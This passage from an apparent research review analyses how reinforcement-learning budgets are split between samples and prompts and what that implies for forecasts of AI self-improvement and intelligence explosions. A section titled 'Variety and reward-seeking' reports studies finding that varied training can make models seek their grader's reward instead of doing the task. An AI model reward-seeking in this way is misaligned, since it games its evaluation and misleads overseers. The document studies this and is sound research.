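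In math and chemistry tests with models of 3 to 7 billion weights, PODS reached ordinary GRPO's best accuracy at least 1.7 times as fast. It saves training time, not samples, and how much it saves depends on the length of the answers. Grade-school math problems have short solutions, so updates take up much of each step. In the main stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, generation took up most of each step, so training on fewer answers could have saved little time.

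### Samples per visit and the size of the bank

The preference for hundreds of samples per prompt is compatible with the results on supervised training, where new prompts usually did better than more answers to old ones once the data set was large. In one round of supervised training, the developer visits each prompt once, so on a fixed budget, doubling n halves the number of different prompts. In reinforcement learning, the model usually returns to the same prompts many times, so a larger n can mean fewer visits to each prompt rather than fewer prompts.

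The table divides 3,840,000 samples in three ways, with 32 prompts per step and a bank of 6,000.

| Samples per visit (n) | Steps (M) | Average visits per prompt | Total samples per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15,000 | 80 | 640 |
| 64 | 1,875 | 10 | 640 |
| 512 | 234 | 1.25 | 640 |

All three splits use the whole bank and draw the same total number of samples per prompt, C/D, where D is the size of the bank. They differ only in whether the model writes its 640 answers to a prompt in 80 small groups or in one or two large ones. Small groups let later answers come from a better model, while large groups give each update more answers to compare. The developer gives up new prompts only if n exceeds C/D, because the run then ends before using the whole bank.

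This also helps explain why short runs with a fixed number of samples per step favour a larger P. With 8,192 samples per step and only 50 steps, a run with 32 prompts per step would use at most 1,600 of the 6,000 problems, while one with 512 would cover each problem about four times. Once a run is long enough to cover the bank several times, a larger P adds no new problems, and the developer can raise n instead.

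The number of different prompts clearly mattered when Cheng and colleagues changed the size of the problem bank. Raising n to 512 continued to help with 6,000 problems, but with 500 the best n levelled off at 256, and the model overfitted at 512. At the budget in the table, a bank of 500 would mean 7,680 samples per problem, so it isn't surprising that the model learned those problems at the expense of others. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that additional answers to the same questions help less and less, although their model learned from another model's correct answers.

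In supervised training, the fifth correct solution to a problem may add little to the first four. In GRPO, the model also learns from wrong answers, and the hundredth sample may be the only correct one in a group that would otherwise be useless. The best n is therefore probably higher in reinforcement learning, even without repeated visits to each prompt, but how much higher is unclear. A direct test would use every prompt once and compare, say, 6,000 prompts with 640 samples each against 60,000 prompts with 64 each. For runs that can't revisit prompts, Cheng and colleagues suggest that using more prompts per step may be better.

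### Variety and reward-seeking

A broader bank can affect what kind of strategy a model learns, as well as how well it scores. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for the same compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. One of these is reward-seeking, in which a model tries to work out what its grader will reward instead of simply doing the task.

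As a rough example, suppose a developer spreads 1,000 updates evenly over 100 kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind gets reinforcement from ten updates, while a habit of working out what the grader wants could get it from all 1,000. If all the updates were on one kind of task, both habits could get the same amount. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with an earlier toy model. Even if reward-seeking starts out very rare, enough task variety can make it dominant by the end of training, and the variety required follows a power law in how rare it was at the start.

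The variety in these models comes from different environments. Going from 500 to 6,000 math problems with the same kind of answer key adds much less variety, because a trick for solving math problems works on all of them. Changing n or P doesn't affect the variety of the bank, so the prediction mainly concerns developers who add new kinds of task to get broader abilities.

Evidence that reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found in July 2026 that reward-seeking can increase over the course of training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with public versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. These studies compared models at different stages of training, so they don't test whether the variety of training environments affects reward-seeking.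 Testing that would require runs with equal budgets and different numbers of environments.

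## What the allocation results imply for forecasts of self-improvement

Some forecasts of AI progress assume that a developer can keep using computing power to improve models by having each model generate training data for the next. The allocation experiments are relevant to how fast this could happen because they measure how much computing power another training round takes and how much it improves the model.

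### Amplify, distil, repeat

The argument has four premises. A model gives better answers when it uses more computing power, for example by drawing many samples and keeping the best. Training can teach the model to give answers of that quality directly. The improved model can then start another cycle from a higher level. Finally, computing power grows fast enough to run each new cycle.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, combines these premises in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. Inference compute is the computing power a model uses to produce answers. Ord calls the use of extra inference compute "amplification" and the training that follows it "distillation".

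Ord's proof of concept is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. Given a position, its network estimates which moves a skilled player would choose and who will win. In each round, the program played 25,000 games against itself, calling the network thousands of times to search through possible continuations. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search favoured and the winner of each game, and used the improved network to guide the search in the next round.

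After 36 hours, the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to none. A run of 40 days and 29 million games raised its estimated Elo rating to 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the final network reached 3,055, about the level of a human professional.

At 25,000 games per round, 29 million games are enough for 1,160 rounds. If each round had needed twice as many games as the last, starting from 25,000, they would have been enough for about ten.

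For language models, Ord suggests letting a model reason at length, training a new model to give the resulting answers without the reasoning, and repeating. Each cycle might take much less time than a large training run. In a less radical version, reasoning models write proofs, programs and carefully edited essays, and developers add the best of them to the next model's training data.

Ord thinks the full loop might not work. It might plateau quickly, need ever larger models to absorb the gains, take too long per round, take too many rounds or require years of engineering.

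### Why Go is an easier case

The rules of Go determine the winner of every game, so a program can't raise its score by exploiting a judge's mistakes. Most tasks for language models have no such rules, so overoptimisation limits how much amplification a developer can get from more samples.

Self-play also produces an endless supply of new positions, and their difficulty stays suitable because two equally strong copies each win about half their games, however good they become. A language model with a fixed prompt bank runs out of useful prompts as it improves. Search can suggest a better move even in a lost position, whereas rejection sampling provides no training data for a prompt on which every sample fails.

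AlphaGo Zero also only had to get better at Go, whereas a developer who trains a language model on math problems usually hopes that the improvement will carry over to other tasks.

### Two ways for the loop to stall

AlphaGo Zero's rating is 2,130 Elo points higher with search than without it. By the standard Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search. So search was still much stronger than the network alone when progress stopped, but the network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting the moves search chose. A larger network might have learned more, which is why Ord worries about growing model sizes.

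The language models in the earlier self-training experiments seem to have stalled instead because selection improved less and less on their ordinary answers. A larger model doesn't solve this problem by itself. The developer needs a better judge, new prompts or a stronger method of amplification, and extra computing power helps only if it can provide one of these.

The loop can continue even if training captures only part of the gain from amplification, as long as amplifying the new model gives better answers than amplifying the old one did. Strozzi's results are discouraging because the trained models solved fewer tasks with 64 samples than the original model had.

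These experiments used small models and mostly repeated the same recipe. A large company can change the recipe when gains slow. For example, raising the group size in BroRL brought small further gains. The evidence is therefore much stronger against repeating a fixed recipe many times than against self-improvement in general.

### How many rounds a year of growth buys

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*), while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The two rates can differ because inference performance can improve much more than raw chip speed suggests (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

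Suppose a developer's generation budget grows 4.6-fold and each round has to be twice as large as the last, as in the best schedule in *Spend Wisely*. The total cost of T rounds is 2^T − 1 times the cost of the first, so the larger budget pays for about log₂ 4.6, or 2.2, more rounds. If the budget grows by a factor b and each round is g times as large as the last, the number of extra rounds is roughly

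ln b / ln g.

The following table varies both factors. It is an illustration, not a forecast.

| Growth of the budget | Each round 1.5 times the last | Each round 2 times the last | Each round 3 times the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 4.6-fold | 3.8 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 15-fold | 6.7 | 3.9 | 2.5 |

The bottom row describes a developer that triples its spending while the price of answers of a given quality falls to a fifth, so its budget, measured in answers, grows 15-fold. Both assumptions are at the low end of Epoch AI's estimates. *Data Insights* estimates that compute spending grows threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, and *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. A budget that grows 15-fold still buys less than twice as many extra rounds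 as one that grows 4.6-fold.

If rounds can stay the same size, a budget 4.6 times as large allows 4.6 times as many rounds. AlphaGo Zero improved over more than a thousand rounds of equal size, so round size doesn't always have to double. A forecaster who assumes it must should explain why a lower learning rate, or another way of averaging out noise, wouldn't work instead.

The value of the extra rounds depends on how quickly their gains shrink. The next table assumes 2.2 more rounds every year, starting after a round that gained one point. It interpolates between whole rounds.

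| Each round's gain relative to the last | Gain in year 1 | Gain in year 2 | Gain in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 times | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.002 |
| 0.7 times | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Equal | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 1.2 times | 3.0 | 4.4 | 6.6 |

In the earlier logic-puzzle experiment, the ratio was about 0.3. At 0.7, all future rounds together would add only 2.3 points, however much computing power the developer had. Raising the budget 15-fold instead of 4.6-fold would increase the first year's gain from 1.3 points to 1.8. A forecast therefore depends much more on this ratio than on the growth of computing power.

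Round size and gain per round may also be linked. In the toy model from *Spend Wisely*, the best growth factor for the rounds equals the factor by which each round shrinks the distance to the target. Rounds that have to triple in size therefore also make more progress per round than rounds that have to double. Whether rounds double or triple, a budget 4.6 times as large shrinks the remaining distance by a factor of 4.6. A forecast that takes the growth factor from one experiment and the gain per round from another could be badly wrong in either direction.

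Drawing more samples without training in between would improve results much more slowly on hard tasks. By the earlier estimate, halving the unsolved share of the software issues in SWE-bench Lite takes about 320 times as many samples. If the number of samples grew 4.6-fold a year, one halving would take almost four years. The argument for rapid improvement therefore depends on training to make hard prompts easier from one round to the next.

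Training rounds also take time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies how long each pass around a feedback loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time. Some models of self-improvement predict that capability becomes infinite at a finite date (a vertical asymptote). Ord shows that this can't happen unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero, no matter how quickly the improvements grow.

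If each training round is twice as large as the last and the rounds use the whole of a budget that grows 4.6-fold a year, the time between rounds settles at about five and a half months, which is how long the budget takes to double. Growth in computing power then keeps the loop going but doesn't speed it up. To shorten the cycle, the developer would have to learn from smaller rounds or make generation more efficient at an increasing rate.

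### How far inference can replace training

Letting a model reason for longer is another form of amplification. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) measured how far longer reasoning can make up for less training in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. The project was part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed an international agreement to limit the computing power used in training runs.

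Ruiloba Portilla estimated from public test results that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs roughly 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude more) to reach the same performance. In the example behind this figure, models needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on a graduate-level science benchmark, while models with ten times the training compute needed 111,300. That is a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, so the published estimate seems slightly too high. Both figures are within the range of one to two orders of magnitude that Villalobos and Atkinson found in an earlier study.

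At an exchange rate of 1.4, a 4.6-fold increase in inference is worth about a threefold increase in training compute. But scores levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens, so a model can't keep producing better training data just by thinking for longer. Models with more training compute also did better at every token budget.

The study covers single runs of varying length, not repeated sampling and filtering, which Ruiloba Portilla leaves for further work. It also doesn't measure how much of the improvement a new model retains after training, so the exchange rate describes only the amplification half of the loop.

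Public data don't show whether any company is running the complete loop, but Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for it are in place. Developers increasingly train models that are small relative to the amount of training data, which makes generation cheaper. The cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of tests has also fallen by a median of 73-fold a year, although the estimate varies widely with the method. These trends would help a company generate training data, but they would also help it serve customers cheaply, so they are weak evidence that the loop is already running.

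### The share of computing power that goes into data

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of three companies' research spending on computing power went to the final training of released models.

| Company | Research spending on compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
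| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The remainder paid for experiments, unreleased models, synthetic data and other research, and Denain and Wu could not separate these. Some synthetic data is also counted outside the remainder, because samples that a model generates during its own final reinforcement learning are part of the final training run. Given these figures, companies could be spending either a small or a large share of their research compute on generating data.

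This uncertainty matters for forecasts because a company can increase its generation budget faster than its total compute by moving compute from other uses. Raising generation's share of research compute from 5% to 50% would multiply the generation budget by ten, enough for 3.3 more doubling rounds. The company could do this only once, and it would have to run fewer experiments.

AI companies also have to divide their computing power between research and customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. About half of it went to research and training in 2025, a smaller share than the year before, so research compute grew more slowly than the total. According to Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. If so, companies have to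 turn down more paid work than before for every token of training data they generate.

### Does reinforcement learning scale poorly?

Ord has also argued that reinforcement learning, the online version of the loop, gives poor returns on computing power. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. On a math competition benchmark, using 100 times as much compute for inference raised accuracy from around 20% to around 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it from around 33% to around 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times as much compute. If compute grew 4.6-fold a year, a 10,000-fold increase would take six years, compared with three for a 100-fold increase.

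Ord adds that reinforcement learning helps mainly by letting models make good use of longer answers. The developer then has to pay for those longer answers every time someone uses the model.

In its reply, Epoch AI agrees that longer answers account for much of the gain but doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI's charts have few data points and no numbers on the horizontal axis. At much smaller scales, another reinforcement-learning method improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO on comparable benchmarks. OpenAI also had little reason to use this compute efficiently while it was a small part of total training costs. Better methods and more varied tasks have probably increased the returns since then.

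High inference costs may also not last, according to the reply. In April 2025, an OpenAI model needed about 43 million tokens to reach roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. In December, a newer model needed about 5 million, at around a third of the cost. One cause of such savings is distillation from larger models into smaller ones.

Epoch AI's objections make the 10,000-fold figure a poor basis for a forecast, but they don't provide a better one. Falling prices for existing capabilities help the data loop, because a developer can generate more samples of the same quality for the same money, but they don't show that the next capability will be affordable.

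Recent progress gives some reason to doubt that poor returns will soon hold models back. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Bogaart and colleagues report that it scored above an earlier trend for reasoning models. We can't tell from the score how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

### When AI systems do the research

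Models can also speed up AI progress by writing code, running experiments and finding better training methods. This research loop changes how developers train the next model, whereas the data loop turns a model's answers into training material. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled roughly every month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. This is evidence that the research loop is getting stronger, but not that synthetic-data budgets are growing.

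Progress in one loop can help the other. An AI system that found a better judge or a way to write more useful prompts would increase the gain from every later round of data generation. The falling gains in the self-training experiments don't rule out this kind of progress, because the model didn't redesign its own training in those experiments.

The main doubt about the research loop is whether researchers would run out of compute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) study this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* using the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising company increases its compute per worker by σ%.

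The table applies their formula to a company whose compute stays fixed while its research labour grows. Labour and compute start with equal weight. The last three columns give research output relative to its starting level.

| Labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |

If σ is below 1, labour and compute are complements, and output approaches a ceiling however many AI researchers the company adds. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and there is no ceiling. Rapid self-improvement then depends on whether the workforce grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

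Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When they measured compute as a raw amount, σ was 2.58, which implies that labour and compute substitute easily for each other. When they measured it by the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

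The two results differ because the largest models grew quickly. Raw compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee, as they would if it could replace labour. But an experiment at the scale of the largest models became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still devoted a growing share of research spending to compute, which suggests that labour couldn't easily replace such experiments.

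The data are too weak to decide between these results. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This fixes the number of large experiments, which they acknowledge could badly distort the second estimate. Denain and Wu imply that OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was about nine times its training compute, although the two papers may define training differently. An incorrect ratio would affect the estimates of σ only if the true ratio changed over time.

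Cheng and colleagues found their rules for the best group size using models with at most 8 billion weights. If such rules hold for much larger models, a company can search for better training recipes on small models, using little compute. Otherwise, it has to repeat the search at full scale, and a larger workforce of AI researchers would soon be held up by a shortage of chips.

### Is the research loop strong enough?

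In the model of Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, AI progress keeps accelerating without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power if the product of three responses exceeds 1: the response of algorithmic efficiency to research effort, of research effort to AI capabilities, and of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when a given level of capability requires less training compute.

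One analysis assumes that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so the response of efficiency to effort is about 1. It estimates the response of capabilities to efficiency at 6.5, with capabilities measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Progress is then self-sustaining if each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point on the index actually raised productivity by about 9%. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold increase in productivity from AI over a period in which its models gained 16 points, and 4^(1/16) is about 1.09. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the gain per point is increasing.

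This conclusion depends on the assumed speed of algorithmic progress. One estimate they list is a tenfold yearly improvement for the whole process of building a model. Changing only that figure lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But if the true productivity gain were twofold, each point would be worth only about 4%, which is too little for either threshold. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again. Their calculation therefore can't firmly establish whether AI research is above or below the threshold.

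In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider what would happen after AI systems took over all AI research. They report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

Their central quantity is r, the return to research effort. If r is above 1, the growing AI workforce more than makes up for the increasing difficulty of new discoveries, and progress accelerates. They cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. With average values, software quality takes 4.5 months to double the first time, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After about a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

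The estimates of r are very uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90% interval extends below 1, where progress slows down. Even small differences above 1 change the forecast. The average values correspond to an r of about 1.4, but if r were 1.1, the same calculation would give about five years to reach ten times today's pace.

The equation also leaves out shortages of compute and data, which Chan and colleagues discuss separately. Most estimates of r come from years when compute was growing rapidly, so gains attributed to better algorithms may have come partly from more chips. But the estimates also mostly exclude improvements made after initial training, such as reinforcement learning, and including these could raise r.

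Ord raises another problem with equations of this kind, which make the speed of progress proportional to a power of the current level, A^s. If s is above 1, A reaches infinity in finite time. If the speed is instead proportional to A log A, growth is still faster than exponential, but A never reaches infinity in finite time. Historical data over a limited range could fit both formulas about equally well, even though their long-run predictions differ enormously.

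### Where data generation enters the forecasts

The table compares how these works represent generated data.

| Work | What drives progress | Treatment of generated data |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought essay | Repeated amplification and distillation | Central, but without equations or a budget |
| Whitfill and Wu | Research labour and compute | No separate term |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Algorithms, compute and data | Data is a separate input in the fuller models but not in the calculation of the 15% threshold |
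| Chan and colleagues | AI research labour | Better synthetic data counts as a software advance |

None of these forecasting models represents samples per prompt, the number of prompts or the number of training rounds. A general efficiency term can be a reasonable simplification if data generation improves at about the same rate as everything else the term covers. It becomes misleading if gains from repeated rounds run out while other algorithms keep improving, or if better judges and prompts suddenly make each round much more productive.

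Data may account for a large part of what such a term measures. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Some of that progress, such as better filtering of internet text, looks like a one-time gain. Progress in reinforcement learning tasks and environments may last longer, and AI systems could help design them.

Chan and colleagues also expect internet data to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Estimates from a period when human writing was plentiful may then be a poor guide to a period when models generate most of their own training data. Returns could be lower because training rounds repeat what the model has already learned, or higher because developers can direct generation towards skills the model lacks.

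### The best case for each reading

The case for fast improvement is strongest in programming, mathematics and parts of AI research, where programs can check answers quickly. Models can write new tasks as old ones become too easy, which brings these fields closer to Go. The skills they learn there are also the ones they need for AI research, so the data loop could strengthen the research loop, which could then produce better judges and training methods. Forecasts based on small experiments with fixed recipes would greatly underestimate this process. Computing power doesn't need to grow very fast if each discovery makes the next round more productive or reduces the computation it requires.

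One reason to expect slower improvement is that the measured gains shrank within a few rounds, even when the judge was exact and the tasks were new. More samples per prompt can't compensate for long, because their value levels off or an imperfect judge starts to reward errors. In fields such as biology, checking an answer may take a real experiment, so other abilities might improve more slowly than those that can be checked automatically. Computing power may also grow more slowly than 4.6-fold a year. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023.

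The allocation results favour the slower reading for any forecast that assumes growing computing power and a fixed training recipe. They matter much less for a forecast in which AI systems keep improving the recipe. That forecast depends mainly on how much large experiments limit research and how quickly AI raises researchers' productivity, and current estimates of both are compatible with either reading.

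Companies could provide much better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI systems, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring similar reports. For the data loop, companies could also report how much each successive round improves the model at equal compute, with and without changes to the recipe. If gains shrank when the recipe stayed fixed but recovered whenever AI systems revised it, the self-training experiments would be a poor guide to the speed of self-improvement.
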